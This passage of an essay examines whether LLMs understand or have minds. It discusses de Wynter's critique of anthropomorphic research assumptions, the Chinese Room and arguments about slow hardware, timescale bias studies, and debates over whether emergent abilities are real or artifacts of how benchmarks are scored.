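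De Wynter thinks that sceptics have the same problem. A researcher who assumes that LLMs have no emotions can treat a low score as confirmation only by assuming what the test was supposed to show. If the score is high, the researcher must either give up the assumption or blame the test. According to a passage from the paper quoted in ijyi's *What can Age of Empires teach us about AI?*, the starting assumption affects the choice of test questions, the reading of the answers and even the null hypothesis, the default that the data would have to overturn. De Wynter adds that researchers can make the assumption without noticing. The Decoder gives the example of a paper that sets out to disprove a model's ability to explain itself, which in his view already assumes that the model has a self to explain.

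The problem with negative results is a general one. A prediction $O$ usually depends on a background assumption $A$, a hypothesis $H$ and the claim $E$ that the experiment works properly:

$$A \land H \land E \Rightarrow O$$

If $O$ doesn't happen, at least one of the three is false, but logic doesn't determine which. Astronomers faced this problem in the nineteenth century when Uranus strayed from its predicted path. Either Newton's theory was wrong or there was a planet they didn't know about. They worked out where such a planet would have to be, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they looked for another planet but never found one, and Einstein later explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. In both cases the failed prediction left the cause open, and further observations settled it. Researchers studying LLMs can likewise gather more evidence by giving their questionnaire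 to people diagnosed with anxiety and to a program that answers at random, and by checking whether a model's score predicts its other behaviour.

De Wynter is also too pessimistic about positive results if he means his argument to cover every test of a mental attribute. People often test a supposition by working out what would follow if it were true and then checking. For example, someone who supposes that the program EQUATION contains the relation between time and falling distance can try it on a time it has not been given before. Its success is evidence for the supposition because the program could have failed, as LOOK-UP did.

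The anxiety questionnaire is different if the researchers would read a high score as anxiety and a low score as calm, because then no score would lead them to doubt that the model has emotions. De Wynter's argument works well against experiments like this. His abstract also limits his criticism to assumptions made "independent of the substrate and in a generalised way", which suggests that his target is the sweeping attribution of things like morality. A researcher who asks whether a model has captured one particular relation, and says in advance what would count as failure, can accept most of his argument and continue the research.

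### What the survey of 315 papers counted

To find out how common these assumptions are, de Wynter surveyed 315 papers on AI from mid-2024 to mid-2026. The Decoder reports that he gathered them through two online collections of research and filtered them with OpenAI's model GPT-5.2. He found that 57% of the papers, or about 180, assumed from the start that LLMs have human-like attributes, and that 36%, or about 113, reached conclusions to match. Only 47 papers made such attributes their subject, and 77% of those, or about 36, concluded that LLMs have them.

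Windows Central takes the 77% as a sign of serious confirmation bias. That is possible, but positive findings are also often easier to publish, and some of them might be correct. The survey counts the papers' conclusions and can't show whether they were right. About 11 of the 47 papers didn't conclude in favour, so whatever those researchers assumed didn't guarantee a positive result.

The 57% depends on what counts as an assumption. A Hacker News commenter quotes the survey's rule that papers asking whether LLMs have properties such as musical talent "are assuming them". If all 47 papers that studied human-like attributes were counted only because of this rule, excluding them would reduce the count from about 180 of the 315 papers to about 133, or 42%.

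The rule is also strange. As the commenter says, asking someone whether they can play the guitar doesn't assume that they can. Another commenter defends de Wynter by asking whether your fridge plays the banjo, meaning to show that some questions make sense only if a certain kind of answer is possible. But the fridge question does have an answer, which is no. Someone asking it needs to know what playing the banjo is, but doesn't need to believe that a fridge can play it.

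A better defence of de Wynter would focus on the tests rather than the questions. Researchers who use a test designed for people often assume that an LLM's answers have the same causes as a person's. That assumption is substantial, and a researcher can make it while sincerely wondering whether the model has the attribute. De Wynter seems to have something like this in mind when he complains, in an interview with Gault that ijyi also quotes, that researchers take tokens to mean to an LLM what words mean to a person. Counting the papers that make this mistake, though, would require checking how each one interprets its results, not just the form of its question.

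*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) analyses a much larger set of papers, hundreds of thousands of computer science articles from the past decade, and finds that anthropomorphic terms are common in LLM research and becoming more so. It makes a more practical objection than de Wynter's, arguing that these terms bring assumptions about method, for example that a model must use natural language to reason, or that the best way to evaluate a model is with benchmarks centred on human abilities. A researcher who drops the first assumption can test whether a model does better when it reasons in another format. This is a good reason to be careful with words like "think", whether or not the papers that use them are circular.

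### The null assumption

De Wynter proposes an alternative he calls the null assumption. Researchers should assume neither that an LLM has human-like attributes nor that it lacks them, and should start from the idea that LLMs are non-unique. They should then measure what the system does under stated conditions, without treating the result as evidence for or against the attributes. Suppose a model answers a question and then writes an explanation. Summarised Essays quotes de Wynter's advice to treat the explanation as behaviour, with the inputs and outputs as "just tokens without deeper symbolism". A researcher may report that the model produced the explanation, how often it did so and whether the explanation matched the answer, but shouldn't add that the model understands itself.

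Under this rule, a researcher can report that 42 of 53 models chose walking on a single run of the car wash question. The researcher can also reword the question and report how the number changed, but can't say that the 42 models didn't understand the question or that the other 11 did.

Reports like these are easy to check and repeat, and people who disagree about minds can accept them. Lin similarly recommends replacing the question "does it have a mind?" with one about which tasks a model can reliably perform. But Lin also warns against treating next-token prediction and the lack of a body as proof that a model only manipulates symbols. De Wynter agrees that scepticism can go too far, saying in the same interview that regarding LLMs as "blobs of weights" wouldn't help to explain some of the skills they have shown.

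He is less neutral when he revives Morgan's canon, a rule from nineteenth-century research on animals. In The Decoder's summary, his version forbids explaining a machine's behaviour by higher cognitive processes when a simpler explanation works. This is sensible advice, but it makes the absence of higher processes the default, which is itself an assumption. The rule also caused problems in the study of animals, where the primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see human-like traits in animals that really have them. It also isn't always clear which explanation is simpler. If a program gives good answers about falling objects at thousands of different times, it is simpler to suppose that it uses the formula than that it has stored thousands of separate answers, although using a formula might seem the higher process.

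Researchers can also avoid attributing too much by treating human-like language as a description of a role. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) discusses this idea, which allows "LaMDA is in pain" (LaMDA was a Google chatbot) as shorthand for "within the fiction, LaMDA is in pain". Researchers could then keep their ordinary vocabulary. This works quite well for pain, since an actor can play someone in agony without feeling any. It works less well for understanding. If an actor playing a mathematician has to solve whatever problems the audience shouts out, the actor needs to be able to solve them, and it would be odd to insist that only the character had that ability.

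### The reintroduction argument

The null assumption is a rule about what researchers should report. But people who use LLMs also have to decide which outputs to rely on. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that users can't do this without considering what the model understands. They call this the reintroduction argument, because people who give up the concept of understanding end up reintroducing it under another name.

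They imagine a doctor who asks a model about a perplexing case and gets an intriguing diagnosis. She wants to know whether to trust it, but has resolved not to ask whether the model understands the disease. Describing the model mathematically, as something that turns text into numbers, passes them through layers and returns probabilities, doesn't help her decide, because the description is equally accurate when the diagnosis is ludicrous. If she calls what the model does pattern matching, she still has to ask which kind. She should trust a model more if it tracks how a disease's causes, symptoms and treatments depend on one another than if it tracks only which medical terms tend to occur together. That is the distinction between understanding and parroting, even if she uses neither word.

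Relying on the model's record instead may not help her. Suppose it scored 95% on a benchmark of medical diagnoses. Another model might get the same score by using shortcuts that fail on unusual cases, and she asked for help because this case is unusual. She could look only at how the model did on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what is wrong with the patient, which is what she is trying to find out.

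That leaves the process that produced the answer. She might ask whether the diagnosis would change if the facts that matter changed, or whether it would survive changes that shouldn't matter. She might check that it fits what the model says about the course of the disease and its treatment, or that the model has found a rule behind many separate cases. Queloz and Beckmann point out that each of these already appears in the philosophical literature as an account of what understanding is. (Their own account concerns a model's internal mechanisms.)

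De Wynter could accept much of this. If a doctor changes a blood test result in the prompt ten times and the diagnosis changes nine times, the doctor can report that and attribute nothing. But she also needs a conclusion about a patient on whom nobody has tested the model. To reach it, she has to assume that something about the model stays the same between the test cases and this one, and a list of past inputs and outputs doesn't include that assumption. I think this is the real difference between the two positions, and it would remain even if everyone stopped using the word "understand".

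Someone might object that knowing how a thermometer works is enough for people to trust it on new patients, without thinking that it understands fever. But a thermometer tracks one quantity, whereas the doctor wants to know whether the model has kept track of how a range of facts bear on one another. Some uses of LLMs are closer to the thermometer. When de Wynter filtered papers with GPT-5.2, for example, checking a sample by hand would have given a reasonable estimate of the model's error rate on the rest, as long as the rest were similar. The reintroduction argument is most convincing for cases unlike anything in the record.

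The argument also covers far fewer attributes than de Wynter's paper does. The doctor doesn't need to know whether the model is anxious or feels empathy, so she could follow the null assumption about those and still ask what it understands. The argument doesn't imply that the model understands her patient's disease, since her checks might show that it was parroting. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she needs a concept that distinguishes between models and between outputs, which a single verdict on all LLMs can't do. Even if she believed that no LLM understands anything, she would still have to decide which of two models' diagnoses to take more seriously.

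## Whether slower or stranger hardware changes the answer

An LLM made of goats would be far too slow for anyone to use. A common response to such examples is that hardware matters only through the performance it allows. Searle would disagree, because he thinks that even a very fast machine can lack the causal powers that understanding requires. People who accept this response still have to say what kind of performance they mean, and an extreme case helps to separate the kinds.

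### One token in 2,500 years

The Perceptron Apparatus is a wooden disc 1.2 metres across. Five rings of brass sliders hold the numbers in a small neural network, and people multiply them by hand on a sixth ring, a circular slide rule. Depending on its weights, the network can recognise handwritten digits or act as a tiny language model, predicting the next letter of a word from the previous three. The device performs about one multiply-and-add every ten seconds, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *The Perceptron Apparatus*.

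Suppose that a team ran an LLM at that pace. A fairly small LLM has 8 billion weights. To produce a token, the team has to multiply each weight by an incoming value and add the result to a running total, which makes about 8 billion steps (attention adds some more):

$$8 \times 10^{9} \times 10 \text{ seconds} = 8 \times 10^{10} \text{ seconds} \approx 2{,}500 \text{ years}$$

A team that started when Socrates was born would by now almost have finished one token. Each token of the prompt takes about the same time, so if the car wash question were 30 tokens long, the team would produce the first token of the answer after about 76,000 years.

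Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chip, which the ANU School of Cybernetics uses as a comparison, is rated at about 20 quadrillion such operations per second. At that rate, the 8 billion steps take less than a millionth of a second. Fetching the weights from memory makes the chip slower in practice, but even if it took a thousand times as long, it would finish in under a millisecond.

### What the slow copy keeps

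The calculation doesn't depend on how long each step takes. If the team stopped for a century halfway through a token, the next step would still have the same inputs, so the team would produce the same tokens as the chip. A Language Log reader makes this point about consciousness by quoting Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*: "One instruction per century. One instruction per millennium. It makes no difference." Interruptions affect a brain more, because the charge in a neuron leaks away between signals.

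A copy of a language model running on slower hardware has the same internal structure as the original, so the two don't differ on a model-based account of understanding. The copy also gives the same answers, so on an ability-based account it lacks an ability the original has only if the account includes a time limit.

All this assumes that the hardware can hold every number and calculate accurately, which real hardware may not do. The apparatus has room for only a small network, and its operators read the trained weights off posters. At 5,000 numbers to a page, the weights of the LLM would fill 1.6 million pages. A slide rule is also accurate to only about three digits. Rounding is often harmless, and developers round weights to make LLMs cheaper to run. But if "walk" and "drive" are almost tied, a tiny error can change which one the LLM outputs, and every later token depends on that choice.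 Tired operators would do more damage, since one slip in every million steps means 8,000 slips per token. A large enough herd of goats, however, could reproduce a chip's arithmetic exactly, because each goat is in one lane or the other. A copy with too many errors is a different and probably worse model, however fast it runs.

### Training by hand

Could anyone have trained the LLM on the apparatus? By a standard estimate, learning from a token takes about three times as many steps as producing one, because the corrections to the weights require calculations of their own. If the training text has 15 trillion tokens, a realistic amount for a recent model of this size, the total is

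$$3 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{23} \text{ steps}$$

Doing this by hand would take about $10^{17}$ years, or eight million times the age of the universe. A single B200 would need about seven months even at its full rated speed, which is one reason developers train on many chips at once.

Here the hardware matters a great deal, because its speed determines which models anyone can make. But once a model exists, people can copy its weights to a machine that could never have produced them. The copy even keeps the original's past in one sense, since its weights are what they are because of the same training. So the need for fast hardware in training doesn't show that understanding needs fast hardware afterwards. (Whether abilities appear suddenly as models get larger is a separate question.)

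### Thinking fast enough

Some abilities do depend on speed. The slow copy couldn't drive a car or warn a doctor in time that a patient was getting worse. Dennett (1987) argues in *Fast Thinking* that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening quickly enough to look after itself isn't intelligent in practice, however complex it is. He compares two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower and made of beer cans and string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the world. He thinks we could therefore call the fast one "literally a mind", but not the slow one.

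Dennett thinks speed matters relative to the surroundings, and he doesn't believe that some critical speed produces a mysterious new effect. The beer cans would therefore lose nothing in a world where everything else was a million times slower too. This standard is awkward for understanding, because whether a system understands would depend on how fast its surroundings are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a reply by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who denies that extreme slowness rules out thinking or consciousness. The entry adds that meeting aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do would show nothing about our ability to understand our own languages.

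Much of what people ask of LLMs also involves surroundings that don't change while the model works. A written question stays the same, and a correct proof is still correct 76,000 years later, though it may no longer be useful. By Dennett's own relative standard, the slow copy is fast enough for a question without a deadline.

I think speed matters more for learning by acting. If a robot that needed a year to process each camera image pushed a cup off a table, its next image would show the cup in pieces on the floor. It would have trouble learning how its push caused that. So people who think understanding comes from contact with the world have a reason to care about speed, although a robot could learn at normal speed and slow down later.

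Dennett also used speed to explain how the brain's chemistry might matter. He cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs $10^{15}$ operations per second, which was 100,000 times faster than the parallel computers of the day. He added that the figure could be far too low if molecules inside each neuron do part of the computing. He was ready to bet that anything as quick-witted in the real world as C-3PO, the *Star Wars* robot, would have an organic brain in control. The B200's rating is 20 times Sejnowski's estimate, so the brain no longer has the advantage on that estimate alone. But the brain's operations and the chip's may not be comparable, and nobody has ruled out computing by molecules. Engineers can still test this version of the view that physical make-up matters by building the robot and seeing whether it keeps up.

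### The luminous room

Searle himself regards speed as irrelevant to the Chinese Room. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, reply with a story about James Clerk Maxwell, who proposed in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. They imagine a critic who argues as follows:

1. A man in a dark room moves a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, this produces electromagnetic waves.
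2. The room stays pitch dark.
3. Electromagnetic waves are therefore not enough to make light.

Maxwell was right, and the room does contain the waves. The man is moving the magnet about $10^{15}$ times too slowly for human eyes to detect them. Searle's room may likewise seem to contain no understanding because of how he set it up. The Churchlands agree with him that the room doesn't understand Chinese, because they think following rules for symbols is the wrong kind of process. They had more hope for brain-like networks, the family that includes LLMs. But they object that Searle assumes symbol manipulation can never produce meaning, which is what he needs to prove.

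Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, answers that light and symbols aren't alike. Physicists can explain light by tracing physical causes, but a 0 or a 1 has no physical powers of its own, since anything can stand for it, from a voltage to a beer can. If supporters of strong AI appeal instead to the physics of the machine, he argues, they give up the claim that only the program matters.

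This leaves out the pattern of causes in a running machine, which is what functionalists care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a parody by Chalmers in which a recipe is only symbols and no symbol is crumbly, yet someone who follows the recipe gets a crumbly cake. Searle can still ask why a causal pattern should be enough for understanding, and the luminous room analogy doesn't answer that question. It only shows that his failure to see understanding in the Chinese room is weak evidence that there is none.

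The psychologist Steven Pinker takes the story to be mainly about speed. He thinks Searle has slowed the computation so much that people no longer think of it as understanding. This reading could weaken the case that slow machines can understand, because electromagnetic waves that oscillate slowly have a longer wavelength than visible light, and eyes don't respond to them. If understanding were like visible light, a slow machine would lack it. But a slow copy of an LLM differs from the original only in how long it takes to answer.

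### A nation with radios

Searle also describes a Chinese gym, full of people who speak only English and who pass signals to one another like the units of a neural network. The Churchlands calculate that copying a brain this way would take $10^{14}$ people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths. They say that if anyone did build such a system, we should assume by default that it would think.

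Block had already used a crowd to argue against functionalism. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, he imagines giving a two-way radio to each of a billion people in China. Each person carries out one small part of a program that describes someone's mind, and the radios connect the people to one another and to an artificial body. For an hour, the body behaves as the person described by the program would. A functionalist has to say that the whole system has the same mental states as that person, including any pain. Block finds this very hard to believe, especially for conscious experience. He also rejects the reply that the crowd would be too slow to have a mind. We might meet intelligent creatures whose conversations we could follow only in time-lapse films, and he thinks it would be crude to deny that they have minds because of their time scale.

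Suppose that people met the artificial body first and took it for a person, then changed their minds when they found out about the radios. Block could fairly say that they had learned something relevant about how the body produces its behaviour. Such a discovery does matter for his giant table of stored conversations, because the table has no internal states that function as beliefs. But Block stipulated that the crowd carries out the whole program, so the crowd has those states. People learn that its parts are large and don't know what the whole is doing, but neurons don't know what the brain is doing either. As an objection to the crowd's understanding, this seems to me to show only that the crowd is a strange place for a mind.

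The objection is stronger for experience, because nobody knows which features of a brain produce it. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Andy Clark accepts that a system with very large working parts might feel nothing, but says functionalists can require organisation at a finer scale, such as that of a neural network.

Strangeness also depends on the observer. Pinker cites a science fiction story in which aliens can't believe that humans think, because our heads are full of meat. Both sides of the debate over machine minds also use absurd cases. In *AIs are not people* (2026), Belrose, a former researcher on the inner workings of AI models, reports finding that every theory of AI consciousness leads to absurd conclusions, and now holds that AI can never be conscious. But Chalmers thinks that denying experience to silicon also has an absurd consequence in the case of Joe, who is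 wrong about nearly everything he experiences. If both views have such odd consequences, we can't use oddness to choose between them.

### Minds in a Word document

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang makes an argument of this kind, also about consciousness, in *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious* (*The Atlantic*, June 2026). When an LLM writes a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, nobody thinks it has brought them to life. Chiang says that if the prompt asks for a conversation between a user and a helpful chatbot, the chatbot is just as fictional, even when a real person types the user's lines. In a passage quoted by Language Log, he says that being open to consciousness in LLMs is the same as being open to it in Microsoft Word. Every document containing a conversation would then hold several dormant minds, which would wake whenever someone loaded the file.

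80,000 Hours' *Ted Chiang is wildly overconfident about AI consciousness* points out that a text file doesn't compute anything, even when it is open. Word displays the letters, while an LLM that receives the same text carries out billions of steps whose results depend on the text's content. In *Contra Chiang on machine consciousness*, Shevlin (2026) thinks that current models are probably not conscious, at least in any way much like humans or animals, but that suggesting they are is not a basic error. He answers Chiang's phrase "sentence continuation" much as Cappelen and Dever answered "just autocomplete".

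Chiang is partly right, though, because between two messages, a chatbot's side of a conversation may exist only as text and a set of unchanging weights. The slow copy shows this clearly. At almost any moment, it is only written numbers and someone reaching for a slider. These numbers differ from a Word document because the later ones depend on the earlier ones in the way the weights specify, whatever the speed. If the team stopped work for good, little would distinguish the numbers from the document.

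Even a long pause may not matter much for understanding. We say that a sleeping person understands English because of what they could do when awake. If a running model understands English, a stored model could understand it in the same sense. A Word document containing a conversation could not understand English in this sense, because it has no means of continuing the conversation.

Chiang also stresses that an LLM generates only one word at a time. In *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog asks whether an animal that made one movement every second would be unconscious for that reason. Presumably it wouldn't, and it is hard to see why one movement a year would be different.

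### How pace changes the impression of a mind

*Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007) measured how much speed affects these reactions. In one study, 240 people rated how fast 22 animals, plants and objects move and how much each seems to have a mind. The further a target's speed was from human speed, the less mind people saw in it, with average correlations between −0.44 and −0.63 in the three groups surveyed. Beliefs unrelated to speed, about sloths or houseflies for example, could explain this result, so the next study used unfamiliar targets. Sixty-three students watched films of robots, moving shapes and toy figures at a normal human pace, at 7% to 45% of that pace, or at 2.5 to 8 times it. They rated the targets as most conscious, thoughtful, intentional and intelligent at the normal pace. Another 49 students gave higher ratings to pedestrians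 walking at a typical speed than to those walking at about half or one and a half times that speed.

In the last study, 94 students watched a purple blob ooze down a street and eat a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob moved identically in every version, but the people behind it moved at the same speed as the blob, a third of its speed or 3.3 times its speed. Students rated the blob as having the most mind when the people matched its speed. The effect was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in the ratings.

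Dennett might say that the students were partly right, because a blob among faster creatures is less able to cope. But they also gave the blob lower ratings when it was faster than everyone else, which should have given it an advantage. Their ratings seem to have depended on how similar the blob was to humans rather than on its practical intelligence.

These results are a reason to distrust the feeling that a very slow machine obviously understands nothing. They don't show how strong the bias is for an LLM whose calculations are done by hand, since the slowest film ran at about a fourteenth of normal speed and the studies concerned movement, not written answers. The bias may not be specific to judgements about minds. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, suggest that people may just feel more positive about others who move at an average speed. But a general dislike of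 slow things would still distort judgements about the Chinese Room.

Designers choose much of what LLM users see. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* lists names, voices, faces, turn-taking, emotional language and the use of "I" among the human-like cues they can add. It also warns that better performance over a long conversation could strengthen the impression of a mind without making it more accurate. That impression also depends on the audience. The review describes a study by Spatola and colleagues in which participants judged how well mental, human or spiritual descriptions fitted scenes of people interacting with robots. East Asian participants with stronger animistic beliefs were readier to attribute thought to robots, but not emotion, while for Western participants it was the other way round.

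Chiang thinks that someone who produced an LLM's sentences by repeatedly pressing the middle suggestion on a phone keyboard probably wouldn't feel they were talking to anyone, even though the sentences would make perfect sense. This would be easy to test. A study that compared a chat window with a map full of goats could add this keyboard, vary the delay from a second to a day, and ask participants to rate correctness and understanding separately. If a longer delay lowered only the ratings of understanding, most people would call that a bias, though someone who agreed with Dennett might side with the participants.

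## Whether abilities jump or only seem to

Moving an LLM to slower hardware delays its answers, but training a larger model, or training the same one for longer, changes the answers themselves. People who say that understanding depends on performance often mean this second kind of change. They think that small models only imitate and that something new appears in larger ones. The best-known evidence for such a change is a set of graphs from 2022 in which small models fail a test completely and larger ones abruptly start to pass it.

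### The curves of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. One example is an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Models must add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion weights. The smaller ones scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion weights. A model of that size took about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations to train. Google's LaMDA models stayed near zero until they reached 68 billion weights and $10^{23}$ training operations.

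Scores on the MMLU exam followed a similar curve. The exam has four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including history, law and mathematics, so guessing gets 25% right. DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models scored about 25% at 7 billion weights. The largest Chinchilla, with 70 billion, and the largest Gopher, with 280 billion, did much better.

People usually take the definition to mean that the ability is absent below some level and that nobody could have predicted its arrival from the scores of smaller models. Wei and colleagues treat the second claim as a consequence of the first, since scores at chance give a forecaster nothing to extrapolate. But the ability could be absent and its arrival still predictable from some other measurement. For example, ice stays solid up to 0 °C, but we can predict when it will melt by tracking its temperature.

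Wei and colleagues allow that an ability may appear at different sizes in different models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance, while the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models, both more than twice as big, did not. They suggest that better training data or a different design may explain this. They also discuss Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be at fault. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion weights without the design change they had proposed. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from GPT-3's failure that this kind of model couldn't tell word meanings apart.

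### How a score can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, accept that the curves jump but doubt that the models do. Suppose that an answer is five tokens long and the examiner gives credit only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$:

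| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

A model that goes from 20% to 50% accuracy per token has improved a great deal, but its score is still close to zero. The next two improvements are no larger, yet the score rises sharply. The last column, which counts errors instead of perfect answers, falls at a steady rate. A short test makes the jump look even sharper. The model in the first row answers only about one question in 3,000 correctly, so it will almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test and seem to lack the ability altogether.

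To connect this with size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of weights $N$ grows. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the accuracy is then roughly

$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx \left(e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}\right)^{L}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is a negative one. Nothing in the formula jumps, but for long answers its graph looks much like the published curves. Real tokens aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so this is only an approximation.

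Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in another way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an underlying quantity rises smoothly but the benchmark records only whether it has passed a threshold. On the car wash question, for example, six models in *The Model Says Walk* preferred walking. Their odds differed widely, but if the software always picks the likelier word, all six fail. A developer who brought a model's odds in favor of walking from a million to one down to nine to one would have made enormous progress without changing its score, and a little more progress would turn every failure into a success.

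### What rescoring the same answers shows

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they gave credit only for perfect answers, the models showed the usual jump on answers four or five digits long. But performance improved steadily with size when they scored the same answers by how many token changes each needed to be correct. They also generated many more questions and found that even the smallest model gave perfect answers more often than chance.

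"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that, on BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the abilities an earlier list had marked as emergent appeared under just two measures. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model's preferred option is the right one. The percentage is weak evidence by itself, because it depends partly on how many tasks use these measures. As a more direct check, the paper rescored tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities a model gives the options are from the correct answer.

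They then created jumps on purpose in networks that process images, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. One set of networks compressed and rebuilt photographs, and their error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the photographs that a network rebuilt to within a fixed error, this ability seemed to emerge suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a series correctly.

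These experiments show that a measure can create a jump, and the arithmetic results make it likely that this happened in some well-known cases. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show it happened in all of them, and that LLMs may have other abilities that really do appear abruptly.

A jump that comes from the measure can still matter. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that people often care about exactly what the all-or-nothing measure records. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so a model that gets 80% of digits right is of little use as a calculator. A model's usefulness may therefore jump even though the model improves gradually.

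### A threshold in loss instead of size

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the measure was responsible for the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability small models gave to the right answers rose as model size increased, even while their scores stayed at chance, which supports the objection. But on three tasks with written answers, the jump remained when they used measures that give partial credit. This is weaker evidence against the objection than it seems, because Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that two such measures, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, also fall steeply when the error rate per token rises slightly.

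*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence for real jumps. The team trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared their scores on 12 tests with their pretraining loss. On eight tests, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then started to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese called C-Eval, the mathematics word problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of those problems. A loss of 2.2 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%.

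The models' size made almost no difference once the loss was the same. When the researchers followed three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights through training, the points for all three fell on the same curves. A small model trained for longer can therefore reach the threshold before a large one trained only briefly. This fits the observation that Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion weights did better on MMLU than GPT-3 with 175 billion.

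Du and colleagues repeated the comparison on MMLU and C-Eval with two smoother measures, and the threshold remained. One was the probability given to the right option. The other was the Brier score, which improved even before the threshold, but they explain why this doesn't show that the models were learning the answers. With four options, a model that knows nothing and gives each of them 25% has a Brier score of

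$$(1 - 0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

where lower is better. A model that also knows nothing but is always certain of its guess averages 1.5. It can therefore get from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less sure of itself. The same effect may account for part of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA.

The researchers didn't apply the smoother measures to the word problems, so the jump there may still come from the measure they used. The figure of 2.2 applies only to models trained on their text with their tokenizer, since the loss depends on how predictable the text is and how the tokenizer divides it. They compare the threshold to delayed generalisation in small networks, but they don't explain why the threshold falls where it does.

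### Training runs that succeed and fail

A developer who trains only one model of each size can't tell how much of a jump in ability is luck. Training starts from random weights and uses the text in random order, so two runs of the same size on the same data produce different models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues measured this variation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained 200 very small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't.

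As the models got wider, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Suppose it was 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive sizes. Someone who trained a single model at each size would most likely see two failures followed by two successes, and report a jump between the second size and the third. Someone else could repeat the experiment and find the jump in a different place.

There was also a real threshold, but at a smaller model size than single runs suggested. Models with one layer, however wide, never managed the longer sums. In models of a fixed width, some runs first succeeded at three layers, but it took more layers for most runs to succeed. The split between the groups remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with the model's largest loss on any token of the answer, so the scoring didn't cause the split either.

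An experiment with grammar bears more directly on understanding. Researchers trained models on artificial English sentences, some of which showed statements being turned into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" These examples fitted two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb, and a simpler one moves whichever auxiliary comes first. To see which rule a model had learned, the researchers tested it on sentences where the two give different results. For "My unicorn that doesn't sing does move", the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn that doesn't sing move?" and the simpler one gives "Doesn't my unicorn that sing does move?" Models with three layers got around 70% right and followed neither rule consistently. Models with six layers were more systematic, but some were systematically wrong. Most of the 80 runs got 100% and some got 0%.

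Zhao and colleagues couldn't afford to train 80 full-sized LLMs, so they took Qwen2.5, an LLM from Alibaba, randomised its last layer 80 times and trained each copy further on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some copies with half a billion weights ended near 0% on MMLU, and the rest at 25% or higher. All the copies with 1.5 billion weights scored around 25% or above. A score near 0% is worse than guessing, and the researchers attribute it to the copies not answering in the multiple-choice format. They think learning this format drives the jumps on MMLU.

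If they are right, a jump on MMLU is poor evidence that a model has suddenly come to understand history or law, since it may have learned much of the material earlier and only just learned how to answer. This can't fully explain the jump in the models that Du and colleagues trained, which scored 25% beforehand, not zero. But those models may have been choosing among the options without yet connecting them to what they had learned.

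### Forecasting an ability before it appears

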